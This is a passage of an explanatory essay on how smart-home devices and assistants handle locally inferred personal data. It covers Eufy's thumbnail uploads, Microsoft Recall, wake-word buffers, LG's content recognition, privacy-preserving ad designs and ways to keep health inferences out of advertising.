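| Memory | Price from | What it recognises or does locally |
|---|---|---|
| 16 GB | $899 | People, vehicles, packages and pets, and whether they enter, leave or linger |
| 32 GB | $2,999 | More kinds of object, what people are doing, and automations requested in ordinary language |
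| 128 GB | $9,999 | Larger models with a fuller understanding of events, and skills added by developers |

The cheapest hub can't distinguish dogs from cats, although image classifiers that can do this take up only a few megabytes. Some of these limits are probably due to pricing decisions rather than hardware.

### Eufy's thumbnails

Eufy, a brand of the Chinese electronics company Anker, sold home security cameras that it promised would store data locally. It told buyers on its website that "no one has access to your data but you" (9to5Google, *Eufy caught lying about local-only security cameras with footage sent to cloud*). On 21 November 2022, the security consultant Paul Moore publicly asked the company why his "local storage" doorbell was sending faces to its servers unencrypted, and why he could watch his camera's stream without logging in (Showers, 2022, *Eufy responds to allegations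 of insecure cameras, violation of privacy laws*).

In a statement to customers, eufy said that its cameras stored all video and did all face recognition locally, but that sending notifications with a preview picture meant briefly placing a thumbnail on a rented Amazon server. It apologised for not making this clear and promised to reword the setting and its marketing. Customers replied that the statement did not address the video streams. One reported that two cameras were uploading face thumbnails even though notifications had never been on. Another had blocked a camera from the internet and found that the app would no longer show the locally stored video.

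Anker went further in January 2023, acknowledging problems with its web portal and encrypting the streams viewed there. It said only 0.1% of its daily users used the portal (MacRumors, 2023). New York's attorney general later investigated and found that some streams were open to anyone who had the link. *Attorney General James Secures $450,000 from Companies Selling Home Security Cameras* (2025) announced a settlement with three distributors of the cameras.

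None of these findings involved advertising, but one convenient feature let data leave the home, contrary to the promise on the box. Both halves of eufy's account could have been true, because face recognition can run in the home while pictures of the faces go to a server.

The thumbnails still go to the cloud if the owner chooses picture alerts, but the company now discloses this. Mozilla Foundation's *eufy Indoor Cam S350 Privacy Review*, written after the settlement, found that setup required an Anker account and that the app shared usage analytics by default. The reviewer also saw the camera look up Facebook's internet address and could not explain why. Unlike the customer's camera in 2022, this one kept working with its internet access blocked at the router. Blocking access this way is a good test of any supposedly local device.

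### Recall's local database

The original version of Microsoft's Recall kept its data on the PC, but other software there could read it. Recall took a screenshot every few seconds, extracted the text and stored it in a database. Willison (2024) quotes the security researcher Kevin Beaumont, who tested Recall with ordinary data-stealing malware. Microsoft's own security software detected the malware, but its automatic response took more than ten minutes, and by then the data had been stolen. Another researcher, Alexander Hagenah, published a tool that extracted the database's unencrypted contents.

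Microsoft postponed Recall's general release in June 2024 and rebuilt it. Microsoft's *Update on Recall security and privacy architecture* (2024) describes the new design, in which Recall is off unless the user turns it on, and the user can remove it. Recall encrypts the screenshots and the search index, because the index also contains private text. The encryption keys work only inside an enclave, a protected area of memory that even the PC's administrator can't read. To search, the user has to sign in with a face or fingerprint (a PIN is the fallback), and the permission expires after a while. A filter is supposed to keep passwords and card numbers out of the screenshots.

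Microsoft released the new version of Recall to owners of compatible PCs in April 2025. That month, the University of Pennsylvania's security office strongly urged its administrators to disable it, according to GeekWire's *One year after its rocky launch, Microsoft's Windows Recall still raises security* (2026). In tests of a preview version, Recall's filter for sensitive data worked only on two shopping sites, according to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft Recall screenshots credit cards and Social Security numbers*. The Register tested the filter again in 2025 and found that it usually worked when a word such as "password" was on the screen but still missed some sensitive data, according to PC Gamer's *New report alleges Microsoft Recall is still screenshotting credit card numbers*. A filter that depends on such clues is a weak basis for a promise never to store certain data.

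Hagenah examined Recall again in 2026. iTnews' *Microsoft says new Windows Recall bypass isn't a vulnerability* reports that he considered the encryption and the enclave sound, but found a weakness in the program that displays the screenshots, which runs outside the enclave. Once the user has signed in, other software running under the same account can get the decrypted contents through that program. He could also extract some screenshots and metadata without the Recall sign-in. Microsoft reviewed his report for about a month and closed the case, saying the behaviour was within Recall's documented design.

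Microsoft has a point that the enclave must release a screenshot before anyone can view it, and its timeouts shorten the exposure. But a buyer who heard "encrypted and isolated" would hardly expect that any program running under the same account could collect the results.

On the bedroom speaker, the program in that position could be an advertising player that the maker itself installed. If the player runs under the same account as the program that displays the morning report, encrypting the stored counts won't stop the player from reading them. The maker has to give the two programs separate accounts and stop the advertising player from communicating with the report program.

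## Discarding the raw signal and limiting what remains

Separate accounts keep the software that plays ads from reading bedroom audio only while the operating system enforces them, so erasing the audio is safer. A maker can erase the signal within seconds, fit a sensor that records less, or filter the signal before other software receives it. But the inferences that remain after these steps are often the ones an advertiser would pay for.

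### The wake-word buffer

A voice assistant has to process sound before anyone addresses it, or it would miss the wake word. It usually holds this audio in a ring buffer, a small block of memory in which new audio overwrites the oldest. IBTimes Australia's *LG Denies Smart TVs Secretly Record Conversations After Researchers Allege Standby Spying* mentions that the wake-word systems of Amazon, Google and Apple all keep a short buffer on the device. At 16,000 samples a second and two bytes per sample, three seconds of audio take up 96,000 bytes. The buffer should be in working memory, which loses its contents when the power goes off, and the designer has to keep the audio out of crash reports.

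Wake-word detection usually has two stages. A small, low-power detector runs all the time. Designers tune it to miss very few real uses of the wake word, so it also reacts to many other sounds. Each reaction activates a larger model, which checks the same few seconds of buffered audio. If the small detector raises 50 false alarms a day and the larger model rejects 98% of them, the assistant starts recording once a day when nobody has called it. Some assistants check once more on the company's servers, so a little audio leaves the home before the final decision.

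The bedroom speaker could count coughs the same way. A small detector reacts to any sudden sound, and a larger classifier separates coughs from slamming doors. The audio is gone three seconds later, but the count of 41 remains. A buffer limits how long audio exists, but not how many classifiers can process it. "We store no audio unless you say the wake word" would be true of this speaker even though it keeps the cough count.

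### False activations

When a wake-word detector activates by mistake, the device records audio it should have discarded. In *When Speakers Are All Ears*, Dubois and colleagues (2020) played 134 hours of television shows twice near popular smart speakers and looked for activations when nobody on screen had said the wake word. The highest rate was 0.95 false activations an hour, or 1.43 for every 10,000 words spoken. On some devices, one false activation in ten lasted at least 10 seconds, long enough to record about 25 words of conversation. Those speakers are now old, so the rates are weak evidence of how current models perform.

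Lawsuits over such recordings took longer to resolve. Apple agreed to pay $95 million over Siri in a settlement made public in January 2025, and Google agreed to pay $68 million over Google Assistant a year later. In both cases, customers alleged that the assistants had recorded private conversations after false activations and that the contents had influenced advertising. Some of the Siri plaintiffs said they had seen advertisements for Air Jordan shoes and Olive Garden restaurants after talking about them. Both companies denied wrongdoing, and Apple said it had never used Siri data to build marketing profiles. Because the cases settled, no court decided whether the recordings had affected any advertisements. Past purchases could also explain what the plaintiffs saw.

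### Sensors that record less

A device can't leak data that its sensor never captured. A common type of heat sensor measures temperature at 64 points, in an 8 by 8 grid, while a high-definition camera frame has 1,920 × 1,080 pixels, or 32,400 times as many. Software can use the heat sensor's 64 readings to tell that someone is in bed, but not to recognise a face or read the label on a medicine bottle. The sensor's hardware sets this limit, so a software update can't remove it.

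However, a sensor that records less can still reveal as much about health. A 60 GHz radar has a wavelength of 5 mm. If a sleeper's chest moves 1 mm closer, the reflected wave travels 2 mm less, which shifts it by 2/5 of a cycle, or 144 degrees. The radar can easily measure this shift. It captures no pictures or speech, but it can follow breathing through a blanket, which is hard for a camera.

| Sensor in the bedroom | What it can't capture | What software can still infer |
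|---|---|---|
| 8 × 8 heat sensor | Faces, speech, text | Whether someone is in bed, and how often they get up |
| Radar | Faces, speech, text | Breathing rate, restlessness, hours of sleep |
| Microphone that outputs only loudness | Words | Noisy nights, and possibly coughing |

The maker of a sleep tracker should choose between these based on which unwanted inferences each one makes impossible. With the heat sensor, the tracker cannot infer low mood from the user's voice, but it could still infer insomnia, which is one of the labels that data brokers sell.

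### Filtering out personal details

If an application needs a detailed signal, a filter can try to remove what the application doesn't need. *Protecting Activity Sensing Data Privacy Using Hierarchical Information Dissociation* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) presents such a filter for the motion sensors in phones and watches. Android lets apps read these sensors more than 200 times a second without asking the user. A step counter can therefore collect data that also reveals the wearer's age and sex, and perhaps the hand movements of someone typing a password.

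The Hippo filter sits between the operating system and the apps. In its mildest setting, it adds random noise to the motion data and then uses a trained neural network to remove it. The result still looks like walking or jumping, but the small peculiarities that reveal who is moving are gone. In the stronger settings, the network generates a new signal from a summary of the activity. At one level, smartwatch data no longer shows hand gestures but still shows walking. At the next, it shows only that the wearer is moving about.

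In the experiments with the mildest setting, the chance of correctly inferring a private attribute fell to 50%, while activity recognition remained about as accurate as on the raw data. For an attribute with two equally common values, 50% is no better than guessing. Wang and colleagues also considered a reasonably demanding attacker, who knows how the filter works and trains a new model on filtered data.

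These results are for motion data, and bedroom audio may behave differently. Such experiments also show only that particular attacks failed, whereas differential privacy limits what any attack can learn from the output. More importantly for the speaker, Hippo works because age and sex are irrelevant to counting steps. A similar filter could perhaps hide who coughed, but it couldn't hide the coughing, because the cough counter has to detect it, and a seller of cough syrup could use that same information to target ads.

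### From 2.8 gigabytes to one bit

One day of audio at 16,000 samples a second and 16 bits per sample comes to

16,000 × 16 × 86,400 ≈ 22 billion bits, or about 2.8 GB

A device needs only one bit to record whether someone in the household is ill on a given day. A year of these daily records fits in 46 bytes, while a year of audio takes up about a terabyte.

Information theory explains why so little data can be worth so much. Let H be the true state of the household, S the raw signal, and T anything that software computes from S. Mutual information, written I, measures in bits how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The data processing inequality then guarantees that

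I(H; T) ≤ I(H; S)

No processing of the signal S can add information about the household. Training a classifier on thousands of other people's coughs makes it better at finding the information in S, but everything it infers about this household still comes from S. If the software also uses shopping records, they count as part of S.

The inequality offers limited reassurance because its two sides can be equal for the question a seller cares about. Suppose someone is ill in 10% of households on a given day. The uncertainty about any one household is then 0.47 bits, so even a perfect recording can provide at most 0.47 bits about whether someone there is ill. A yes-or-no detector that is right 90% of the time, for ill and healthy households alike, provides 0.21 bits. The detector discards all but one of the 22 billion bits but may keep nearly half of the useful information.

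Suppose 100 of 1,000 households have someone ill. The detector correctly flags 90 of them and mistakenly flags 90 of the other 900. Half of the flagged households therefore have someone ill, compared with 10% of all households, and this fivefold increase gives the detector its commercial value. In the earlier example, the same factor raised the value of the cough-syrup advertisements from $1 to $5 per thousand showings.

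Making the label vaguer therefore achieves little. A speaker that stores "more coughing than usual" instead of a count of 41 loses detail that a doctor might want, but almost nothing that an advertiser would use. It is better to limit which labels the device creates and how long it keeps them. If no feature needs a low-mood label, the maker can leave it out. A speaker that erases each night's count at noon can't infer that someone has had a cough for three days, though its owner also loses the weekly chart.

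### Transcripts that survived deletion

A deletion rule that covers only the raw signal can leave behind what software has derived from it. In May 2023, the FTC and the US Justice Department accused Amazon of keeping children's Alexa recordings indefinitely by default and, when parents asked for deletion, of erasing the audio but keeping written transcripts in some of its databases. Amazon disputed the allegations and agreed to pay $25 million. The court order required it to delete certain data and barred it from using voice data covered by deletion requests to create or improve products.

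The case was about retaining data and training speech software, not advertising. But an advertiser could search a transcript for the word "asthma" much more easily than a recording, so a company that promises to delete audio should also promise to delete transcripts and search indexes.

### How automatic content recognition works

Televisions provide the clearest example of a company processing a signal locally, discarding it and using what remains for advertising. Automatic content recognition, or ACR, is software that identifies what is playing from compact fingerprints of the picture or sound. Rijo (2026), in *One LG TV mapped 38 devices on the network*, describes how LG's version handles audio, based on the work of a researcher called MrBruh who decompiled the television's software:

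1. The television converts the soundtrack to a single channel with 8,000 samples a second. This removes everything above 4,000 Hz.
2. It divides the audio into 40 chunks of 100 milliseconds, each with 800 samples.
3. A fast Fourier transform calculates how much energy each chunk contains at each pitch.
4. The software combines the 40 results into one fingerprint.
5. The television uploads the fingerprint.

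A server then looks for the fingerprint in a database of known programmes and advertisements, much as a phone identifies a song. A match shows what the television was playing and when. Matches collected over a few weeks might show that a household watches cartoons at six in the morning and many programmes about back pain.

Wendell of Level1Techs, another of the researchers, said that LG's software samples about six seconds and then pauses, a limit he described as the industry's precaution against accidentally capturing continuous conversation. A laptop's video call could still pass through the television as ordinary sound, but its fingerprints should match nothing in the database unless someone on the call is watching television.

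In a statement excerpted in Slashdot's *LG Responds to TV Spying Allegations* (2026), LG says that ACR makes no voice recordings or screenshots and that the resulting information may be used for "audience segmentation". These claims are compatible, and a maker could say the same about a bedroom speaker that used a cough classifier instead of a programme database.

### Gamers Nexus and the LG televisions

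On 7 September 2026, Gamers Nexus, a YouTube channel that tests computer hardware, published a two-hour investigation of LG televisions it had bought in shops. The investigation cost around $70,000 and took more than 500 hours of staff time. Three independent researchers captured the televisions' network traffic, installed a certificate that let them decrypt part of it, and decompiled the software. The devices included the G5 and G3 televisions, a 43-inch QNED model and a smart monitor.

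The most useful measurements compare traffic before and after the owner accepts LG's agreements. In the first sample below, the G3 was only displaying a laptop's picture, and nobody had accepted the agreements. Alphonso, LG's advertising subsidiary, runs the ACR service.

| Television and use | Endpoints contacted | Connections | Connections to Alphonso's ACR service | Data reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
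| G3 as a monitor, before consent, one hour | 8 | Not reported | None observed | 8.9 MB in total |
| G3 as a monitor, after consent | 29 | 107 | 44 | About 4 MB to Alphonso |
| QNED as a monitor, about 50 minutes | 22 | 157 | 54 | 5.2 MB |
| QNED showing LG Channels, about 50 minutes | 60 | 847 | 618 | 4.5 MB |

The sample before consent supports LG's claim that ACR stays off until the owner agrees to it. In that sample, though, the television contacted LG's customer-data and advertising platforms before its owner had agreed to anything. After consent, ACR continued on the HDMI input, so using an external streaming box to avoid LG's software doesn't prevent the fingerprinting.

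Gamers Nexus estimated that one television sends about 4 GB of ACR data a month. At the rates in the table, the television would have to run nearly around the clock to send that much. Volume is also a poor guide to the contents, since four megabytes an hour is about 9,000 bits a second, enough for compressed speech of telephone quality. The researchers' conclusion that the uploads were mostly text fingerprints therefore depends on the decryption and decompilation. *Testing Smart TV Tracking*, which examined ACR opt-outs, notes that encrypted captures generally reveal destinations, timing and volume but not the full contents. Gamers Nexus could not decrypt everything, according to Mediasat's *LG smart TVs found scanning home networks, vulnerable to covert audio recording* (2026).

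The televisions also sent and collected data unrelated to the soundtrack. When someone watched LG Channels, the television's requests to look up internet addresses contained readable channel identifiers, so the internet provider could tell which channel was on. The televisions also scanned the home network. ChannelNews' *LG Smart TVs Are Hard Core Spying When Both On & Off* reports that one television found 38 devices, including smartwatches, thermostats, an air purifier and employees' phones that had never connected to it. Repeated scans could show when each family member is home. LG confirmed the scanning and called it a standard function for connecting to nearby devices.

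### Did the televisions keep speech in standby?

The most alarming claim was that LG televisions keep audio from the room while the screen is dark. In one demonstration, a G5 kept recording after the researchers disconnected it from the internet, and they retrieved the audio once it was back online. CyberInsider explains that they had already taken control of the television, so the demonstration shows what an attacker could do with LG's hardware and security flaws but doesn't establish that LG records conversations. Some coverage obscured this difference by reporting that the television "uploaded" the audio.

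Gamers Nexus reported that the televisions kept plain-text transcripts of voice commands in their logs, and that the microphone stayed active for 10 to 15 seconds after speech ended. It also said it had recovered transcripts of conversations from a television in standby.

LG replied that its televisions "do not collect or record ambient conversations". According to the company, they process speech only after someone presses the voice button or says a wake word that the owner has enabled. The audio used to detect the wake word stays on the television, which deletes it immediately. LG also denied that a television used offline uploads speech-recognition results later. But in its longer statement, LG acknowledged that voice commands can leave recognition results and technical logs.

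The two accounts may overlap more than either side suggests. If someone gives a command and goes on talking to a partner, a microphone that stays on for another 15 seconds will pick up part of the conversation. A false activation would also capture conversation. LG could classify the resulting text as part of a voice command, even though anyone reading the log would see a private conversation. This is a guess about the logs, but a tester could check it by playing invented sentences, without the wake word, to an unmodified television in standby and searching its storage for them.

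LG's revised terms of service make television owners responsible for obtaining visitors' consent. Lawyers might want that clause even if the televisions recorded only deliberate commands, since a visitor can be talking in the background. The clause therefore doesn't settle whether the televisions record anything else, although BGR's *Is Your LG TV Listening To Conversations?* treats it as confirmation that they record people nearby.

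Gamers Nexus accused LG of lying and challenged it to publish evidence, according to Information Age's *‘They’re lying’: LG denies ‘spy TV’ claims* (2026). It also pointed out that LG hadn't addressed the security flaws and can't guarantee what its televisions do until it has. This is a fair objection to the breadth of LG's denial, but it isn't evidence of deliberate recording.

LG said that it does not use ACR data for advertising without consent. Anna Maria Mandalari, one of the researchers behind the 2020 study of false activations, told TechRadar that this is not necessarily the same as collecting no ACR data (*LG's denial over TV spying claims*). She wanted LG to explain what it collects, where the data goes, whether LG retains any of it and for what purposes.

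In 2013, LG admitted that some of its televisions kept sending viewing information after the owner had switched that function off. It said its servers did not retain the data and promised a software update. Owners could have detected the transmission by monitoring their network traffic, but only LG could know whether its servers discarded the data.

By November 2026, the dispute had reached Portugal, where the consumer association Citizens Voice asked the courts to investigate, according to TechRadar's *Smart TVs study suggests opting out of data tracking doesn't always work*. One of the association's concerns is that LG's statement didn't directly explain the tests in which a television stored audio while offline.

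## Constraining advertising and upselling that run on the device

LG's televisions upload fingerprints because the database that identifies programmes is on a server. The bedroom speaker doesn't have to upload anything to identify a cough, because it does that on the device. Like the cough-drop speaker described earlier, it can then choose from advertisements sent to every speaker, so a tester watching its network traffic might see nothing unusual.

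An assistant can advertise without a stock of advertisements. If it infers that a user is in a low mood on a Sunday evening, it can offer a trial of a meditation app, or the maker's own premium subscription, in the same voice it uses for the weather forecast.

Some researchers have proposed selecting ads on the device to protect privacy, and Google spent years trying to build this into its browser and phones. Their designs hide a lot from advertisers but still let them learn some things.

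### Adnostic and Privad

*Adnostic* (Toubiana, Narayanan and colleagues, written around 2010 and posted in 2017) describes a browser extension that works out a user's interests from the browsing history and keeps both on the computer. When the user opens a page, the advertising network sends about 20 advertisements, each with a topic label, and the extension displays the one closest to the user's interests. It downloads all 20, because fetching only one would reveal the choice. The space on the page also has to be the same size whichever advertisement the extension picks. On a speaker, the equivalent would be audio advertisements of equal length.

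The network still has to charge the right advertiser. Adnostic uses encryption that lets the network add numbers it can't read. Suppose a speaker receives three advertisements and plays the second. It sends back encrypted versions of 0, 1 and 0, with a mathematical proof that exactly one is a 1 and the others are zeros. The network adds each number to that advertisement's encrypted running total. At the end of the month, an independent organisation decrypts the totals but never the individual reports.

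This would mostly fix the billing leak in the cough-drop speaker example. An advertisement that went to only one home would still expose that home, so Toubiana and colleagues suggest rounding the totals or adding a little noise. They left clicks visible, partly because networks use them to detect fraud and because advertisers see them anyway.

Privad, a design from about the same time, hides more. In *Privad*, Guha, Cheng and Francis describe software on the user's computer that subscribes to broad categories of advertisement, such as tennis advertisements for women in one region, and chooses among them locally. Reports of views and clicks travel through a relay run by a separate organisation, which can see which computer sent each report but can't read it. The advertising network reads the reports without learning who sent them. The two organisations could link reports to computers by pooling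 their records.

A small open-source program checks every message the profiling software sends, so the network can keep its profiling code secret. Guha and colleagues acknowledge that the profiling software could still hide information in innocent messages, for instance by reporting an interest in lima beans to signal that the user has no health insurance.

Researchers tested Privad with 2,083 paid volunteers, who had viewed 271,000 advertisements and clicked on 238 by January 2011. They had to assign the test advertisements at random, so the trial showed that the system worked but not whether using local profiles to choose advertisements leads to sales. Reznichenko and Francis later ran a private advertising system for over two months with more than 13,000 users, as described in *Private-by-Design Advertising Meets the Real World*.

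### Google's attempt

Google's Privacy Sandbox, announced in 2019, was a much larger effort to move profiling and ad selection into the browser and later onto Android phones. *The Rise and Fall of Google's Privacy Sandbox* (Grib, Verna and colleagues, 2026) describes two designs, Topics and Protected Audience, and Google's *On-Device Personalization* describes a third.

| Design | What stayed on the device | What left it |
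|---|---|---|
| Topics | The browsing history | A few broad interests, with occasional random noise |
| Protected Audience | The groups that websites had put the user in, and the auction among their advertisements | A request for the winning advertisement, and restricted reports on the auction |
| On-Device Personalization | Most personal data, and the customisation based on it | Results with noise added, or encrypted results for approved server software to combine and add noise to |

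The third design comes closest to what a speaker would need. A business's code runs in a process with no access to the network or the disk. It communicates only with a managing process, which controls what data goes in and out. Outsiders can check the managing process without seeing the business's code.

Google had planned to introduce the browser tools as Chrome phased out third-party cookies, the small files that let advertisers follow people from site to site. In 2024 it decided to keep the cookies, which left advertisers with little reason to switch. *Update on Plans for Privacy Sandbox Technologies* (Chavez, 2025) announced the retirement of all three designs on 17 October 2025, citing low adoption and feedback about their expected value. On-Device Personalization had been due to start reaching phones in the previous quarter.

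Usage figures support that explanation. Jensen (2025) reported in *Intent to Deprecate and Remove* that almost none of the Protected Audience auctions still running had a winner. Xiao (2025), in a notice with the same title, put Topics at 13% of page loads in November 2025 and 4.9% the following June. Google planned to remove both from Chrome 150, but Chrome Platform Status lists the removal of Protected Audience under version 153.

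So the programme failed mainly for commercial reasons, though it had technical problems too. Grib and colleagues cite research showing that an observer who collects someone's Topics over time can sometimes recognise the person again, and that Protected Audience had hidden channels for leaking data. A speaker maker that runs its own advertising could still adopt a similar design, because it wouldn't have to persuade hundreds of other companies to join.

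### Is this better than a central profile?

The designers have a good argument for keeping profiles on the device. A central profile requires users to trust a company with everything it has collected, and Guha and colleagues mention a Google employee who spied on the accounts of four teenagers for months. Employees can't browse a profile that is stored only on the user's device. Toubiana and colleagues add that users could correct their profile in one place, instead of at more than 90 advertising networks. They also suggest that local profiles could let a site such as that of Alcoholics Anonymous, which carried no advertisements, show them without violating its privacy policy.

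For these reasons, selecting advertisements on the device is better than sending the cough count to an auction. But a maker that used any of these designs with its health inferences would be deliberately breaking the non-use promise, because the inference chooses the advertisement. An owner who objects to a sales pitch on a bad evening would object whether the software inferred their mood on the device or on a server.

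### What a click reveals

Advertisers can also learn the inference without receiving it, as Amazon's notice about clicks acknowledges.

Korolova demonstrated this on Facebook in 2010 (*Privacy Violations Using Microtargeted Ads*, 2011). Facebook matched advertisers' targeting conditions against profiles itself, without giving them its users' data, and reported how many people had seen and clicked on each advertisement. Korolova wanted to find the age of a friend who had hidden it from everyone. The friend was the only person at her workplace from her college, so Korolova ran identical advertisements for a woman with that employer and college, changing only the age, from 33 to 37. Only the advertisement for 35-year-olds registered any views, and the friend was 35. This cost a few cents and didn't require the friend to click on anything. The same method correctly revealed the sexual orientation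 of someone Korolova didn't know.

A second attack uses clicks to learn things that aren't in a person's profile. For example, an attacker could show an advertisement for confidential marriage counselling to one colleague and see whether they click on it. For ethical reasons, Korolova tried this only with harmless topics, such as whether someone was hiring.

Facebook responded within a week by discouraging campaigns that would reach fewer than about 20 people. Korolova pointed out that an attacker could create 20 fake accounts to reach that minimum. Faizullabhoy and Korolova (2018) later showed that advertisers could still reach a single person. Korolova knew of no foolproof defence against learning about users from their clicks, and concluded that users who want privacy should avoid clicking on advertisements.

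Keeping the profile on a household device doesn't stop clicks from revealing what is in it. Toubiana and colleagues recognised this problem in their own design. An advertiser could label an advertisement "wrist watches" but write "click here to get five dollars" on it. The device would show it to people whose profiles included an interest in watches, so anyone who clicked would reveal that interest. They proposed screening the advertisements and occasionally showing people random ones.

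The random ones help, but they are expensive. Suppose that 500 of 10,000 homes, or 5%, have someone with a cough. The speakers play an advertisement to 90% of those homes and, because of detection errors, to 1% of the others. If everyone who hears it is equally likely to respond, the chance that a responding home has a cough is

450 / (450 + 95) ≈ 83%

On a speaker, a person might respond by saying "yes, order it", and the order would link the 83% figure to a name and address. Suppose the speakers deliberately play the ad to 20% of the other homes.

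| Share of other homes that hear it | Coughing homes reached | Other homes reached | Chance that a responding home has a cough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 450 | 95 | 83% |
| 20% | 450 | 1,900 | 19% |

The setting in the second row protects people much better, but 81% of the advertising goes to homes where nobody has a cough. An advertiser would pay far less for that advertising, so a maker under pressure to raise revenue will want to lower the 20% figure.

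Equal response rates are also a generous assumption. If people with a cough are three times as likely to respond, the chances rise to 93% and 42%. Even with equal response rates, a home that responds on two nights has about a 52% chance of having a cough if the speakers choose the extra homes afresh each night. A speaker can avoid this second problem by making the random choice once and keeping it for the whole campaign.

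### What advertisers learn about groups

Reporting only noisy totals would hide individual homes better, but advertisers could still learn about the group. *Making Sense of Private Advertising* (Hogan, Chator and colleagues, 2025) starts from a common experiment in which an advertiser shows two versions of an ad to the same audience. A cough-syrup company could test an ad with and without a child's voice. If the ad with the child's voice sells more syrup in coughing homes, those homes probably tend to have children. The company can then target coughing homes with children and test for another trait.

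Hogan and colleagues proved that this is unavoidable in any useful targeted advertising system, even if it protects each person with differential privacy. Their definition of "useful" is modest. People are more likely to see and respond to advertisements that resemble them, the system tends to credit the right advertisement for a sale, and the reports are accurate enough for a statistical test. The proof shows that an advertiser can make up for noise by reaching more people. If a campaign of n people reveals some fact about the audience without any privacy protection, a private system with equally accurate targeting reveals nearly as much with fewer than

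100 × n / ε

people, for ε below 1. At ε = 0.5, that is at most 200 times as many. A large advertiser may be able to afford this more easily than a small one.

Hogan and colleagues argue that the sensitivity of what leaks matters as well as the amount, so the theorem doesn't imply that all advertising is equally bad. They also note that people strongly prefer contextual advertising, which is based on the page someone is reading, although it can leak as much in the worst case.

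### Controls on commercial output

The most reliable way to control a health inference is to keep it away from every program that can sell something. That includes the program that decides when the speaker talks, since a maker could profit from a user's low mood just by making its usual offer on bad evenings. Google's isolated process let business code read personal data but blocked its access to the network. The speaker's maker can reverse those permissions, so that commercial code can use the network but can't read personal data.

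An assistant built on a language model needs particular care because what the owner has just said, such as a description of a miserable week, is still in the model's context when it recommends something. Instructing the model to ignore the conversation is weak protection. It is safer for a separate program, with no access to the conversation, to choose any paid suggestion.

That program should choose only from the current request. It can offer a particular pizza when the owner asks for a pizza, and it stays silent when the owner asks for nothing. The maker also has to control how the assistant passes on the request, because an assistant that rewrites "play some music" as "play comforting music for someone who is sad" has disclosed the owner's mood. Some requests are sensitive in themselves. A person who asks for a cough remedy has disclosed the cough, and an advertiser can learn of it from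 a response. The maker should therefore exclude health requests from advertising.

A fixed list makes the rule easier to check. The maker publishes every paid suggestion the speaker can make, with its wording, its price and the kind of request that triggers it, and uses the same list in every home. For example, a request for a song that isn't in the owner's music plan might trigger an offer of the larger plan, at most once a week. A tester who hears a paid suggestion that isn't on the list has found a violation, without statistics. But the list alone doesn't stop the speaker from delaying a permitted offer until the owner is having a bad evening, so the timing rule has to be just as specific.

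The remaining check is a paired test in which only the inferred mood changes. Guha and colleagues proposed something similar for Privad, where privacy groups would train test computers on chosen profiles and watch for inconsistent behaviour. To test the speaker, an actor can record "play some music" in a flat voice and in a lively one. The tester plays the recordings in random order to speakers with identical accounts and settings, and notes what each speaker offers, when and at what price. The tester also needs to confirm that the speakers inferred different moods, because otherwise identical offers are no evidence that mood doesn't affect them.

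Suppose the speaker makes a paid suggestion after 12 of 400 lively requests (3%) and 30 of 400 flat ones (7.5%). Chance alone would produce a gap that large less than once in 100 tests. If the result is 12 of 400 for both, the maker has passed, but the test could easily have missed a true gap of two percentage points. The maker can run many more trials by setting the mood value directly in a test version of the software, though these trials would miss any selling code that analyses the voice itself.

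### When a useful suggestion earns a commission

Suppose the speaker has inferred low mood on ten of the last fourteen evenings and suggests a course of online therapy. The course is good, and the owner might never have looked for it. The therapy company pays the speaker's maker $30 for each new customer.

This breaks the non-use promise, because a paid suggestion depends on the inferred mood. A maker could reasonably object that a strict rule would deprive some people of help, and that it could disclose the commission. But the commission also gives the company a reason to accept weaker evidence of low mood. With a million speakers, a cautious setting might flag 2% of owners each month and a looser one 6%. If one flagged owner in 50 signs up, the cautious setting earns $12,000 a month and the looser one $36,000. A team that tunes the software for revenue will tell more people that they seem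 unhappy, even if nobody intends to exploit them. The commission also favours paid courses over a family doctor or a free helpline.

It is better for the maker to keep the suggestion and give up the commission. This is difficult because advertising systems often credit a sale to the last advertisement the customer saw. An owner might hear the free suggestion on Sunday, then see an advertisement for the same course on Monday and sign up, and the maker would still be paid. The maker can't prevent this by telling the therapy company which customers to exclude, because that would identify the people with low mood.

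The maker therefore needs a list of health suggestions that excludes its own paid products and any company that pays it commissions for anything. The speaker should name the service without giving a tracking link, so that the owner's visit doesn't reveal what prompted it. A tester also needs to know which companies pay the maker in order to tell these suggestions from advertising, because a paired test will show that the free suggestions change with mood, as they should.

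## Separating inference stores from advertising systems inside a company

Preventing software used for selling from reading a smart speaker's cough counts is enough only while the counts stay on the speaker. If the speaker sends them to its maker's servers and the maker also has an advertising business, the inference store and the advertising system may end up in the same data warehouse, where one query can combine their data.

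Five kinds of barrier can keep them apart. The table lists them roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Barrier | How a cough count could still reach an advertisement |
|---|---|
| Written rules | An engineer doesn't know the rule, or ignores it |
| Access control by purpose | Someone with permission to read the counts copies them into an unrestricted table |
| Labels that travel with the data | The software misses a label, or someone removes it |
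| Separate accounts and encryption keys | An administrator gives an advertising program the key |
| A separate legal entity | The two companies agree to share, or a common owner tells them to |

### Written rules

A written rule doesn't by itself stop software from using data for the wrong purpose. Twitter asked users for phone numbers and email addresses to secure their accounts, for example by sending login codes, but between 2013 and 2019 it also used them for advertising. An advertiser would upload its customers' phone numbers, and Twitter would match them against its own list so that the advertiser could reach those customers on Twitter. According to the FTC, more than 140 million people had given Twitter their details. Twitter disclosed the practice in 2019, calling it inadvertent, and agreed in 2022 to pay $150 million. A phone number looks the same whether someone gave it for security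 or for marketing, so the matching software needed a record of why Twitter had each one.

A large company may not know where its data goes. In 2021, privacy engineers on Facebook's advertising and business product team warned in an internal memo that they lacked adequate control over how Facebook's systems used data, so the company couldn't confidently make commitments such as "we will not use X data for Y purpose". They compared the problem to pouring a bottle of ink into a lake and then trying to get it back. The news site Motherboard published the memo the following year, and Facebook replied that it left out the company's extensive processes and controls for complying with privacy rules. The memo isn't evidence that any particular data reached an advertisement, but a promise to keep household inferences out of advertising is the kind of commitment the engineers said Facebook couldn't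 confidently make.

Someone also has to translate a written rule into code. *Bootstrapping Privacy Compliance in Big Data Systems* (Sen, Guha and colleagues, 2014) shows how slow this can be, using the example of a promise that advertising will not use full IP addresses, the numbers that identify internet connections. A privacy specialist learns in a meeting that the advertising auction uses the address to estimate a person's location, and tells the developers to cut off the last part. Later, an auditor asks whether the code that does this is still there. Each step can take weeks, but on the system that analysed data for Microsoft's search engine, Bing, about a fifth of the code changed from one day to the next.

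### Access control by purpose

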